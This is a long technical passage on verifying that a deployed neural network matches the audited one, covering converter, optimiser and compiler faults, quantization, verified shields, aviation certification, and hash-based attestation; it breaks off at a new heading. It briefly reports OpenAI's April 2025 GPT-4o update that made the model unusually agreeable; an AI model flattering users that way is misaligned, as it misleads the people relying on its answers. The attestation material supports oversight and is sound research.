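Rounding can change a network's results even when the deployed program performs the same operations as the verified one, and usually the operations differ too. Engineers train a network in a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, then pass it through several programs that make it smaller, faster or compatible with the robot's hardware. An auditor has to know which changes each program makes on purpose, because any other change is a fault, and even an intended change can use up the margin by which a proof holds.

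| Step | Intended change | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion to an exchange format or another framework | The way the file describes the network, but not its weights | The converter alters some weights |
| Graph optimisation | The list of operations, but not the function they compute in exact arithmetic | The optimiser merges two operations incorrectly |
| Compilation | The order of operations and sometimes their precision | The compiled program performs a different operation |
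| Quantization | The weights, and often the neuron values, by a small rounding error each | The rounding errors add up to more than the margin |
| Execution on the device | Speed and the order of additions | The program gives wrong results for some batch sizes, meaning the number of inputs it processes together |

### Conversion between frameworks

A converter should copy every weight exactly. Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues (2023), in *DeltaNN*, checked this for three image-recognition networks and every conversion between four frameworks, mostly through ONNX, a common exchange format. Of the 36 conversions, 11 failed. Another 15 produced a network that labelled some of the 5,500 test images differently from the original, and in 11 of those 15, more than 35 per cent of the labels changed.

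Engineers would probably notice a failed conversion or a network that gets most labels wrong, but they could more easily miss a small change. Converting one network from TensorFlow to TensorFlow Lite, a version for phones and other small devices, changed about 4 per cent of its labels. The converter had altered the weights by 0.0003 on average and by at most 0.011. When the researchers restored the original weights, every difference disappeared. The label changes were spread unevenly across classes, and in some, such as one breed of hound, every image got a new label.

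Conversion should leave the weights unchanged, so this fault is easy to find by comparing the two sets of weights directly. *Testing Deep Neural Networks Across Different Computational Configurations* (Louloudakis, 2025) describes a tool that compares the weights, settings and structure of the two networks and tries to repair any differences. The tool repaired 93 per cent of the faulty conversions from the earlier study.

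### Faults in a graph optimiser

A graph optimiser rewrites the network's graph, which lists its operations and how they connect. Operator fusion merges neighbouring operations into one. Suppose a convolution computes 2x + 1, and a normalisation step then subtracts 3 and divides by 4. The result is always 0.5x − 0.5, so a single convolution with new weights can replace both steps. Constant folding calculates in advance anything that doesn't depend on the input, such as the 0.5 and −0.5 here. Neither technique changes the network's output in exact arithmetic, but both can change the last digits in floating point.

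Louloudakis and Rajan (2025), in *OODTE*, tested the ONNX Optimizer, the standard tool for optimising ONNX models. They used differential testing, comparing the outputs of the original and optimised models on the same inputs. With the default settings, 34 of 130 published models gave different outputs after optimisation. For another 12, the optimiser crashed or produced an invalid model. The researchers identified 15 faults, 14 of them previously unreported.

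The researchers applied each of the optimiser's 47 transformations separately to locate each fault. Only two of the 15 faults changed a model's outputs without crashing it. In one, the transformation that merges normalisation with convolution left some models with a chain of extra operations instead of a single convolution. The other silently upgraded older models to a newer version of the ONNX format.

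Most of the faults were less dangerous than these counts suggest. None of the 28 classifiers among the 34 models changed its top-ranked label for any image, and many differed only in the lower-ranked labels of about one image in 5,500. Louloudakis and Rajan treat every difference as unexpected because the optimiser doesn't reduce numerical precision. But regrouping the operations can still swap two nearly tied labels, so a single swap is weak evidence of a fault. The results for SSD, a network that finds objects in images, are much stronger evidence, because its top-ranked label changed in 2.9 per cent of cases.

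Other tools have similar problems. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) generated test networks aimed at particular optimisations and found 29 faults in TVM, a widely used compiler, and 13 in ONNX Runtime.

### Why equal accuracy is not enough

Louloudakis and Rajan compared each optimised model with the original model's outputs, not with the correct answers. The measure depended on the task:

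- For classifiers, they compared the first label and the order of the top five and top ten. Kendall's tau scores two rankings from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. If the original ranks three labels A, B, C and the optimised model ranks them A, C, B, two of the three pairs agree and one doesn't, so the score is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.
- For object detectors, they also divided the area where two boxes overlap by the total area the boxes cover. If a box 10 pixels square moves sideways by one pixel, this gives 90/110, or about 0.82. The boxes match at a threshold of 0.75 but not at 0.9.
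- For models that write text, they measured how many short word sequences the two outputs share.

Average accuracy is a weak test of whether optimisation has preserved a model's behaviour, because new mistakes can offset corrected ones. Suppose a robot's network labels 950 of 1,000 images correctly. After optimisation, it corrects 20 mistakes in open corridors but makes 20 new ones at closed glass doors. Its accuracy is still 95 per cent, but the robot now drives into doors it used to stop for.

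Even identical answers on a test set don't show that a safety property survived, because the proof covered every input in some region and the test set contains only a few of them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProCerDCL*, demonstrated this by altering one layer's weights in a compiled classifier to imitate faulty constant folding. They then made randomly perturbed copies of 30 images and counted a disagreement whenever the original network kept the label it had given the unperturbed image and the compiled one didn't. For each image, a statistical test accepted the compiled network if the disagreement rate was at most 1 in 1,000, rejected it if the rate was clearly higher, and was otherwise inconclusive.

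| Size of the alteration | Changed predictions on 1,000 ordinary images | Disagreement on perturbed copies | Accepted / inconclusive / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.025% | 30 / 0 / 0 |
| 2% | 0 | 0.038% | 26 / 4 / 0 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.10% | 12 / 11 / 7 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.21% | 9 / 5 / 16 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.72% | 7 / 3 / 20 |
| 120% | 18 | 3.8% | 7 / 0 / 23 |

A 20 per cent alteration changed only one ordinary prediction, but it made disagreement on the perturbed copies about eight times as common. Neither test detected the 2 per cent alteration. Detecting it would have required a limit of about 3 in 10,000.

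### Compilers and hardware

The evidence is more reassuring for compilers than for converters. Louloudakis and colleagues compiled their three networks with TVM at three levels of optimisation and ran them on four graphics processors, from a phone-class chip to a server card. No predicted label changed, even at the level that lets the compiler depart from standard floating-point rules.

By the 3/n rule, however, finding no differences on 5,500 independent images supports only the claim that the disagreement rate is below about 0.055 per cent. Li, Zhang and colleagues found lower median rates with two other compilers, 0.041 per cent for TorchInductor and 0.0066 per cent for TensorRT, on perturbed images at the edge of each network's tolerance for noise. Of their 840 checks against a limit of 1 in 1,000, 817 passed, 19 were inconclusive and four failed.

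Li, Zhang and colleagues also reproduced two documented faults in Torch-TensorRT, which compiles PyTorch models for Nvidia processors. In the first, the compiled program used the nearest pixel where it should have blended neighbouring ones. This changed 52 of 10,000 predictions on ordinary images (0.52 per cent) and 6.5 per cent of those on perturbed images. With the fault corrected, the compiled program agreed with the original on all 10,000 ordinary images.

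The second fault changed 1,942 of 10,000 ordinary predictions, so almost any test would have found it. But its effect depended heavily on the image. For some of the 30 images that the researchers checked, nearly every perturbed copy got a different label. For three others, the faulty program passed the test, so a tester who chose only those three would have approved it.

A compiled model's answers can also depend on how many inputs it processes at once, because TensorRT chooses different code for different batch sizes. Processing inputs one at a time instead of in batches of 256 changed four of 25,088 decisions on one network and one of 25,600 on another. These differences are tiny, but a test result strictly applies only to the batch size the testers used.

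### How quantization uses up a margin

Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory and lets a small device use fast integer arithmetic. It rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of some step. If the step is 0.05, a weight of 0.126 becomes 0.15, an error of 0.024. The largest possible rounding error is half a step, or 0.025.

The effect of this rounding grows with the input. With an input of 10, the product rises from 1.26 to 1.50, a shift of 0.24. Suppose this product is part of the score for "drive", and a verifier has proved that "stop" leads "drive" by at least 0.2 whenever an obstacle is near. If the lead was exactly 0.2, "drive" now leads by 0.04 and the robot keeps driving, even though the quantizer worked correctly and the proof still holds for the original network.

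A smaller step reduces the problem. With 8 bits there are 256 possible values, so weights between −1 and 1 need steps of about 0.008. The weight of 0.126 then becomes 0.128, which shifts the neuron's output by only 0.02 for an input of 10. But a neuron usually has many weights, and if it has 100 inputs of size 10 and each weight can be off by 0.004, the total error can reach 4. In practice most of the errors cancel, but an auditor can't count on that for every input the proof covers. Neuron values need rounding too, and their errors pass through the remaining layers.

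Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) show in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* that robustness doesn't always improve with the number of bits, so engineers can't test one version and trust every more precise one. Part of the reason is that a rounded value can switch between too high and too low as the precision increases. For example, 5/16 rounds to 1/2 (too high) with one binary digit after the point, to 1/4 (too low) with two, and to 3/8 (too high) with three.

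In one small network constructed as an example, the quantized versions with one and three bits always give the right answer for a certain input and a range of changes around it, while the two-bit version can give a wrong one. For another input, the two-bit version is always right and the other two can be wrong. A proof or counterexample for the original network, or for a more precise quantized version, therefore doesn't automatically carry over to a less precise one.

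*Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) reports the same irregularity in small trained classifiers. As the number of bits changed, some safety properties alternated between holding and failing. The paper suggests that these properties were close to failing, so any small change could alter the result. If so, properties that hold by a wide margin should be much less affected.

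Auditors can avoid the problem by verifying the quantized network itself, with its exact integer operations. Giacobbe and colleagues did this for a digit classifier with 890 neurons, quantized to between 6 and 10 bits. Their tool took a median of 3 hours and 41 minutes, and up to 16 hours, to find each small image change that caused a wrong answer. A verifier that assumed real-number arithmetic sometimes gave wrong results for the same quantized networks, more often at lower bit counts. The classifier also needed more bits to be acceptably robust than to be accurate on ordinary images.

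### A compiler fault at Anthropic

A fault of this kind reached users of Anthropic's Claude language models in August 2025. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces it to XLA, the compiler that translates the models into instructions for Google's TPU chips. The postmortem also describes two other infrastructure faults, a request-routing error and a misconfiguration that sometimes produced out-of-place characters.

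A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, discards the least likely ones and picks at random from the rest. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its model, when run on TPUs, occasionally discarded the most likely token. The program calculated probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format, but the compiler was allowed to run some operations in 32 bits for speed, so the most likely token could differ from one operation to another.

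A simplified example shows how extra precision can cause this. A probability of 0.3012 rounds to about 0.3008 in bf16. If one operation uses the unrounded value as the cut-off and another compares the rounded value with it, the program discards the token that set the cut-off.

Anthropic added a workaround. In late August 2025 it rewrote this part of the program, fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second fault. To save time, the program used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. The approximation was meant to be harmless, affecting only the least likely tokens in the selection. But for certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled operation sometimes returned completely wrong results.

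Anthropic confirmed that this fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3, although it could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4. It doesn't say what share of requests this fault affected. It reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, then switched to an exact method and standardised some operations on 32-bit precision.

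The fault was hard to find because it depended on things that should not have mattered, such as which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic's usual evaluations missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so its average score barely fell. The company has since developed evaluations that more reliably tell working implementations from broken ones, and said it would run quality checks continuously on production systems.

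The incident affected the quality of answers, and Anthropic reports no safety failure from it. But some users were served by a system that behaved differently from the trained model and sampling rules an auditor would have examined. Checking the weights would not have revealed the difference, because the fault was in the software that used them.

### How to compare the audited and deployed models

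A differential test for a safety property needs more care than a comparison of benchmark scores. A reasonable procedure goes as follows:

1. Take the exact model that the auditors examined as the reference. Compare it with the final compiled program on the real device, using the compiler settings and batch sizes of normal operation, with debugging tools off.
2. Check the steps that should change nothing. After a conversion, for example, the weights should be identical.
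3. Choose the test inputs, including many near the decision boundary, where the network switches from one answer to another.
4. Set the tolerance from the verified margin before looking at the results.
5. Run both versions and record the largest difference in each score, as well as every change of decision.
6. If they disagree, repeat the comparison after each step, and then for each transformation within the faulty step.
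7. Repeat the test after any change to the model, compiler, settings or device.

The inputs should include recordings from normal operation and the situations the specification is about, such as a person close to the robot. Random changes to these inputs cover more of the region around them, as in the experiments by Li, Zhang and colleagues.

Testers can find a decision boundary by repeated halving. Suppose a network chooses "drive" when an obstacle is 0.60 m away and "stop" when it is 0.40 m away. The testers try 0.50 m, keep the half in which the decision changes, and repeat. Ten halvings locate the boundary to within 0.2 mm. If the audited network switches to "stop" at 0.512 m and the quantized one at 0.506 m, they disagree over a range of 6 mm. A test of a thousand random distances between 0 and 10 m would miss that range 55 per cent of the time. With images, testers can search for small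 changes that bring the top two scores together, then repeat the same halving between the original image and the changed one.

The tolerance depends on the proof. If "stop" leads by at least 0.2, each score must change by less than 0.1, because errors in both scores can reduce the lead, as they do with rounding. Untested inputs may produce larger differences than the tested ones, so a measured difference of 0.09 should worry the auditor even though it passes. A tolerance of 0.02 would allow more room for larger differences on untested inputs. Where the specification requires stopping, the tolerance for a change from "stop" to "drive" should be zero, however small the difference in scores.

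Testers also need enough inputs. By the 3/n rule, a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean tests. Testers who check the results repeatedly and stop as soon as they look good need a method that corrects for this. Li, Zhang and colleagues used one that caps the chance of a wrong acceptance at 1 per cent. It typically took about 13,000 tests per image for a limit of 1 in 1,000, and about 129,000 even in the easiest cases for a limit of 1 in 10,000.

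A clean result does not rule out mistakes that both versions make. Its limit on the disagreement rate applies only to inputs like those the testers sampled, so an adversary may still find one on which the versions differ. The result is also weaker than the original proof, because a disagreement rate of 1 in 1,000 would allow 36 of the robot's 36,000 decisions an hour to differ from those of the audited network. To recover a guarantee for every input, the auditor needs either a proven limit on the difference between the two versions or a proof about the steps that produced the deployed one.

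## How can a proof be carried through to the executable?

A clean differential test still allows rare disagreements between the audited model and the program that runs. To rule them out for every input, engineers have to prove something about the program itself or about the steps that produced it. They have four main routes:

| Route | What it proves | What people must still trust | When to repeat it |
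|---|---|---|---|
| A compiler proved correct once | Every program it compiles behaves as its source code specifies | That the source code expresses the audited model, and that the processor works as described | When the compiler changes |
| Translation validation | One particular compilation preserved the program's behaviour | The validator and its definition of each instruction | At every compilation |
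| A certificate rechecked on the final artefact | The artefact has the required property | The checker, and whatever runs the artefact | For every new artefact |
| Verification of the deployed arithmetic | The property holds despite rounding | That the device uses the number format and order of operations in the proof | When the weights, format or order change |

Murray's certifier and the work of Giacobbe and colleagues on quantized networks both verify the deployed arithmetic, but neither would detect a compiler that replaced one operation with another. A correct compiler avoids compilation errors but preserves any rounding errors in the source program. Engineers therefore combine routes. VeriPhy, the toolchain behind the robot example, combines three, although it applies them to a shield rather than a neural network.

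### From a proved model to a running shield

VeriPhy starts with a safety proof and a controller that nobody has verified. Bohrer and colleagues carry the proof to machine code in four stages:

1. An engineer describes the robot and its surroundings in a logic that combines program steps with continuous motion, and proves the rule d ≥ εV safe for every choice of speed.
2. ModelPlex derives the monitors from this proof, and the model's "stop" option becomes the fallback. A further proof shows that the combination is safe for as long as the environment check passes.
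3. The monitors' formulas are reinterpreted using 32-bit whole numbers in place of real numbers.
4. A verified compiler translates the resulting program into machine code for ARM or x64 processors.

The environment check is looser than the equation d₁ = d₀ − vt. It requires only that the cycle has lasted no longer than ε and that d ≥ v(ε − t), the invariant from the safety proof. Suppose the robot drives at 1 m/s for a full cycle of 0.1 s from a distance of 0.50 m, and the sensor then reads 0.35 m instead of the expected 0.40 m. The reading passes because the invariant requires only d ≥ 0 at the end of a full cycle, when t = ε.

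This is sound because the robot in the model can stop safely from any distance of zero or more. But if an obstacle keeps approaching, the alarm may come only when the robot has no room left.

The safety proof comes from a theorem prover called KeYmaera X, which could have a bug. Bohrer and colleagues therefore export each proof and recheck it with a separate program, which they proved correct in a second theorem prover. The proofs are about 200,000 steps long. Rechecking one inside the second prover would have taken days, but the compiled checker took 6.5 seconds on the robot's proof. The checker assumes the proof's arithmetic facts are true, because checking them would have been too slow.

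### Rounding the distance down and the threshold up

VeriPhy stores each quantity as an interval, a lower and an upper whole number with the true value between them. The test d ≥ εV therefore needs a rule for which of these numbers to compare.

Suppose a program counts in whole centimetres, and the robot's top speed is 2.05 m/s. With a cycle of 0.1 s, the robot can travel up to εV = 20.5 cm between checks, which the program stores as the range 20 to 21 cm. It stores the distance to an obstacle 20.2 cm away as the same range. The robot has to stop, because it could reach the obstacle before the next check.

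| Bound used for d | Bound used for εV | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | Upper | 21 ≥ 21 | Drives, and may hit the obstacle |
| Lower | Lower | 20 ≥ 20 | Drives, and may hit the obstacle |
| Upper | Lower | 21 ≥ 20 | Drives, and may hit the obstacle |
| Lower | Upper | 20 ≥ 21 | Stops |

Only the last comparison is safe wherever the true values lie in their two intervals. If the smallest possible distance is at least as large as the greatest possible travel, the true distance is at least the true travel.

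The test is definitely false only if the upper bound for d is below the lower bound for εV. That isn't the case here, so the result is "unknown", which triggers VeriPhy's fallback. This makes the robot slightly too cautious. At 20.8 cm it could safely drive on, but the program again stores 20 to 21 and stops it.

Smaller units make the loss negligible. On the real robot, Bohrer and colleagues measured speed in millimetres per second and time in milliseconds, so their product is a distance in micrometres. With a top speed V of 250 mm/s and a longest cycle ε of 220 ms, εV is 55,000 micrometres, or 5.5 cm.

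The program also has to handle numbers that are too large for 32 bits. Suppose engineers counted distance in nanometres for more precision, which limits a 32-bit number to about 2.15 m. With a slow control cycle of 1.2 s and a top speed of 2 m/s, εV is 2.4 m. Ordinary integer arithmetic would wrap this round to about −1.9 m, and the test d ≥ εV would then pass at every distance. VeriPhy does the calculation with 64 bits, detects that the result doesn't fit in 32, and replaces it with a special value for infinity, so the robot stops.

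The published program takes each sensor reading as a single number, so its intervals do not account for sensor error, and engineers still have to add a margin to cover it. Bohrer and colleagues note that wider starting intervals could in principle represent this uncertainty. For example, a reading of 20 cm would become an interval from 17 to 23 cm.

### Verifying the monitor's own code

A correct monitoring formula doesn't help if a programmer types the wrong comparison sign or tests an old sensor reading. VeriPhy avoids this by generating the monitor's program in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler its developers proved correct in a theorem prover. In each cycle, the program does the following:

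1. It gets a proposed speed from the policy.
2. It evaluates the controller check with intervals. If the result is definitely true, it accepts the speed. Otherwise it substitutes the fallback's.
3. It sends the accepted speed to the motors and reads the sensors again.
4. It evaluates the environment check. If the result is not definitely true, it leaves the loop and reports a violation.

Bohrer and colleagues proved this loop correct for every system that VeriPhy accepts, so nobody has to repeat the proof for a new robot. The compiler's correctness theorem extends the result to the machine code. Together, the proofs establish that the real system is in a safe state as long as the program started in a permitted state, has not reported a violation and has not run out of memory.

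The conclusion depends on code outside the proof. The monitor interacts with the world through six functions, including one that reads the sensors and one that commands the motors. The engineer writes these in C, and the proof assumes that they work as described. If the distance function returned nanometres where the monitor expects micrometres, an obstacle 1 mm away would appear to be 1 m away, and the robot would drive into it.

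The policy must also be unable to overwrite the monitor's memory. Otherwise a faulty neural network could disable the shield without sending any command to the motors. The policy can be written in any language, but the engineers need separate evidence that it is isolated from the monitor.

People also have to trust the cores of two theorem provers, which together have about 12,000 lines of code, as well as a small hand-written parser and some definitions translated by hand from one prover to the other.

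The monitor frees unused memory at the end of every cycle so that it never has to stop for a long clean-up, which could make a cycle late and break the timing assumption.

### What the robot experiments tested

The proof covers every run that fits its assumptions, so Bohrer and colleagues ran experiments to test whether the shield was practical. They placed a small wheeled robot 75 cm from an obstacle and had it drive forward at 10 to 25 cm per second.

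With a careful controller, the robot stopped about 3 cm from a stationary obstacle. It followed the obstacle when it moved away and stopped before reaching it when it approached. The 32-bit arithmetic was precise enough, and the monitors didn't raise excessive false alarms. However, the paper plots individual runs and gives no failure rates.

In simulation, the monitor tolerated small sensor disturbances and detected both large ones and obstacles that moved maliciously. It is unclear whether the fallback then kept the simulated robot safe. The paper's text reports that it did, but the plot's caption refers to collisions caused by the environment. Either result is compatible with the proof, which guarantees nothing once the environment check has failed.

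The robot's laser sensor detected obstacles only about 94 per cent of the time. If it misses one, the monitor evaluates its test correctly but uses the wrong distance, and no proof about the code can prevent the resulting collision.

### One definition for running and verifying a network

VeriPhy leaves the policy unverified. If the safety argument depends on the neural network itself, engineers have to connect a proof about that network to a much larger program, and different tools may compute different functions from the same network. For example, a convolution at the edge of an image needs a rule for the missing pixels. If the verifier fills them with zeros and the deployed program repeats the nearest pixel, the proof is valid for a different function from the one that runs.

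George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, address this by defining the network once in Lean, a programming language that is also a theorem prover. The definition is a graph of operations, each with a single formal meaning. The same graph can process different kinds of numbers:

- With real numbers, it gives the exact function for mathematical proofs.
- With intervals or linear bounds, it gives limits on the output for a whole set of inputs.
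- With a bit-by-bit model of float32, it reproduces rounding.

For the water-tank network y = 3 − ReLU(2x − 1), the input 1.5 gives the output 1, and the input interval [0, 1.5] gives the output interval [1, 3]. Both results come from the same definition, so no export step can introduce a difference between them.

TorchLean can also use proofs found by faster tools. An external verifier such as α,β-CROWN searches for bounds that prove the property and writes them to a file called a certificate. Lean then checks each bound against the network's graph and accepts the certificate only if the bounds are valid and imply the property. If the checker is sound, a bug in the external verifier can make Lean reject a certificate but cannot make it accept a false proof.

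George and colleagues tested the system on 30 questions about a network that classifies handwritten digits. Lean's own methods proved at most six of them, while an external verifier found bounds for 13 in about 8 seconds. Those 13 count as verified only after Lean checks their certificates. To save time, the Lean runs in this test used the computer's ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Lean's logic can't reason about that arithmetic, so even the six proofs depend on trusting it.

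The bit-by-bit model avoids this dependence but is extremely slow. In one experiment, a step in the search for a safe neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary PyTorch and 1,212 seconds with the model, roughly 80,000 times as long. It is therefore more useful for checking a few critical calculations than for running a robot.

In TorchLean, George and colleagues prove that their float32 model agrees with a mathematical description of rounding, provided that no calculation overflows or produces an invalid value. They do not prove that a real processor agrees with the model.

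Fast routines for graphics processors also come from outside Lean. Each one is supposed to match the formal definition of its operation under stated conditions, including the rounding mode and the order of addition. If engineers have tested this match but not proved it, it remains an explicit assumption. Lean's compiler must also be trusted because it has no correctness proof like CakeML's.

### Checking each compilation separately

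Developers update machine-learning compilers daily, so a proof about the whole compiler would soon be out of date. Translation validation checks the output of each compilation instead of verifying the compiler itself. *SMT-Based Translation Validation for Machine Learning Compiler* (Bang, Nam and colleagues, 2022) presents such a validator for MLIR, a compiler framework that TensorFlow and other tools use.

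This validator uses an automatic theorem prover to search all inputs for one on which the two programs differ, whereas differential testing checks only some inputs. If the prover shows that no such input exists, the compilation preserved the program's behaviour.

Exact reasoning about floating-point numbers is slow, so the validator begins with a simpler description. Suppose the compiler has replaced a + b with b + a. The two programs involve at most four different numbers (a, b and the two sums), so two bits are enough to label them. The prover then searches for a rule for addition that ignores the order of the two numbers but still makes the outputs differ. If no such rule exists, the outputs can't differ under actual floating-point addition either. On the team's own test programs, this was on average 13.6 times as fast as exact reasoning.

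The simpler description can also assume that a long sum has the same total in any order. Compilers often reorder sums for speed, and the validator would otherwise reject every such change. But a compilation that passes under this assumption may still change the last digits of the result, so the auditor needs a verified margin large enough to cover the difference. The validator also has an exact mode without this assumption.

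Bang and colleagues found that MLIR simplified x + 0.0 to x, which is wrong when x is negative zero. Floating point has both a positive and a negative zero, and their sum is positive zero. The difference between the zeros seldom matters, but dividing 1 by each gives opposite infinities. MLIR's developers corrected the simplification after the team reported it.

The validator handled only a small part of the compiler. MLIR's own tests contain 2,467 pairs of functions. The validator confirmed 433 tests, failed to confirm eight and ran out of time on another eight.

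The team also checked the compilation of three published networks by splitting the programs into pieces of about ten instructions. For a text classifier, all seven compilation steps passed after an adjustment for the known problem with zeros. For two image classifiers, the last two steps failed because they contained operations the validator didn't support.

All seven are early steps that don't depend on the hardware. A fault like the one in Anthropic's compiled code for TPUs arises later, so this validator would not have found it. Engineers could validate the early steps and use differential tests for the rest, but the result would be only as strong as the tests.

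### Transferring a proof to an approximated network

Quantization is a deliberate change to a network's function, so a validator that requires identical behaviour would reject the quantized network. The auditor can still reuse the original proof by bounding how much the function has changed.

The water-tank network computes h = ReLU(2x − 1) and y = 3 − h, so y is at least 1 for levels x from 0 to 1.5 m. If quantization changes the weight 2 to 2.1, the value inside the ReLU changes by 0.1x, which is at most 0.15. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so y also changes by at most 0.15 and remains at least 0.85. The original proof therefore carries over, and so does any other proof of a lower limit on y over this range with a margin above 0.15.

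The auditors can also reuse part of the original proof and recheck only the first layer. Suppose they recorded that every h from 0 to 2.5 gives an output of at least 0.5. In the quantized network, h reaches at most 2.1 × 1.5 − 1 = 2.15, which is inside the recorded range, so the output is still positive.

If quantization also changes the second layer, to y = 2.9 − 1.1h, the auditors have to recheck the recorded range. The smallest output is now 2.9 − 1.1 × 2.5 = 0.15, which is still positive. This takes more work for a single proof, but it can save time when an audit covers hundreds of small input regions, because they can all share the recorded range and the auditors recheck the later layers only once.

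Reuse can fail even if the approximated network is safe. If h reached 2.6 and the second layer were unchanged, the output would be 0.4, but the recorded range for h stops at 2.5. The auditors would then have to extend the range or verify the network again. After retraining, the weights may have changed so much that neither method saves any work.

### The approach in aviation

Aircraft developers train networks on powerful computers and then run them on small certified ones, so they also have to show that a network still works as intended after the move. EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States are writing a joint standard for this, called ED-324 or ARP6983.

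*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a two-part process. Engineers first specify, train and verify the model. They then implement it under the existing standards for aircraft software and hardware, and have to show that it keeps its performance on the real system. Checks on individual software and hardware items can't establish that the implemented model is faithful to the trained one, so engineers must assess this after integration.

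Carrying a proof through to the executable requires an unambiguous description of the network. The weights alone are not enough, because two teams could use the same weights but handle image edges or rounding differently. Engineers can then show that the implementation computes what the description specifies, either exactly or within a tolerance chosen in advance. A copied file or a correctly rewritten graph of integer operations can match exactly. A quantized network usually can't, so its tolerance has to be derived from the verified margin.

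Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European regulator, EASA, already expects developers to document every transformation between training and operation and to show that none degrades the model's behaviour. If developers later change the operating platform, they have to work out which parts of the assurance to repeat.

The FAA is concerned that the draft standard focuses on the development process rather than the deployed artefact. The compiler faults described earlier support this concern, because a team can follow every conversion procedure and still deploy a program that gives wrong results for certain batch sizes. Only evidence about the final program would reveal this error.

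The standard is still a draft. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments from 1 August to mid-September 2025. At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE planned to publish the standard in June 2026, according to their slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), which also mention about 1,800 comments from an earlier SAE ballot. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now gives a target date of 31 December 2026.

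EASA's regulations are also unfinished. The agency published its first proposal in November 2025 and, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, has not yet responded to the public comments.

The 2025 draft covers only supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and only networks that stop learning before deployment. It also excludes aviation's two most critical assurance levels, A and B, which apply where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. Reinforcement learning is deferred to a second edition, and EUROCAE plans to publish, in June 2027, an analysis of what that would require. A flight-control policy trained by trial and error would therefore fall outside the first edition, even if its developers could prove that the executable matched the trained network exactly.

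## How can an operator show that the running model is the audited one?

A proof about an executable protects a robot only if the robot runs that executable. The simplest check is a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one bit of the file changes the string. If the auditors publish the hash of the weights they examined, the robot can hash its own copy and check that the hashes match.

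The developer can also sign the hash with a secret key, which lets anyone with the matching public key check who approved the file. The operator has to trust the developer to keep the key secret and to sign the right version. A signature on an old version stays valid, so the robot needs an up-to-date list of approved versions.

### What a matching weights file leaves open

Suppose the audited program divides every pixel value by 255 before passing an image to the network, and an update removes this step. The network would then receive numbers 255 times as large, although the hash of its weights file would still match the audited one.

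The number format of the weights can change in the same way. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) used 4-bit versions of three language models. They produced two of these by changing one start-up setting, which quantizes the weights as the program loads them and leaves the file unchanged.

The compiler, libraries and hardware also affect the policy's output, as earlier sections showed. For a language model, so do its tools, its sampling settings (which control how randomly it picks each token) and its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before every conversation). The shield also has its own configuration, and checks on the policy's weights won't catch an error there, such as a threshold typed as 0.02 m instead of 0.20 m.

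An operator can list all these items in a manifest, with a hash for each file, and sign the whole manifest. A model name is a poor substitute for this. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then withdrew it within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that the name didn't change, so researchers who had tested the model days earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still applied.

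They also tested the identifier that OpenAI's interface returns with each answer to indicate which configuration produced it. Between March and May 2026, they sent 11,600 identical requests to each of six model names. Four of the names were dated snapshots, which are supposed to stay fixed, but even the most stable snapshot returned 37 different identifiers. OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the identifier covers, so many of the differences may be harmless variations between servers. An outside auditor can't tell these from changes that matter.

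### Attestation by trusted hardware

A compromised robot could report the expected hash while running a different file. To guard against this, attestation relies on the hardware to identify the software. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, which isolates it from the rest of the machine and encrypts its memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the hardware measures the software at launch and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.

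This measurement doesn't automatically include the model. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the report from an Nvidia graphics processor identifies its firmware and driver. The attested program therefore has to hash the weights and settings itself. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, connect these hashes to an audit:

1. The auditor loads the test code and data into a trusted environment, and the provider loads the model.
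2. The environment runs the tests and signs a statement linking the result to the hashes of the model, code and data.
3. When the provider later loads a model for users, a new environment compares its hash with the signed statement and stops if they differ.
4. With every answer, the environment signs a record that links the model, question, answer and audit result.

The provider can also quantize the model inside such an environment, which then signs the hashes of both versions. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the provider could audit the quantized version and deploy the full one. But the signature proves only that one version was made from the other, not that the audit result applies to both.

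The prototype ran on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 for the same model without the trusted environment and $0.12 for an unquantized version on a graphics processor. Graphics processors with built-in support for attestation add much less overhead. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a throughput loss of 4 to 8 per cent on Nvidia's H100. Attestation took about 1.2 seconds in *EnclaveX* (2026), which is acceptable when a robot starts up but too slow to repeat in every 0.1-second control cycle.

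Anyone who relies on attestation has to trust the manufacturer's design and keys. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that recent designs trade resistance to physical attack for speed. That is a bigger problem for a delivery robot, which a stranger can open, than for a server in a guarded building.

A measurement at launch can't detect later tampering. *AttestLLM* (2025) addresses this for language models on personal devices by rechecking randomly chosen layers while the model runs. Even then, attestation only identifies the program, so an approved version that already contained a compiler fault would still pass.

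### Reproducing an output exactly

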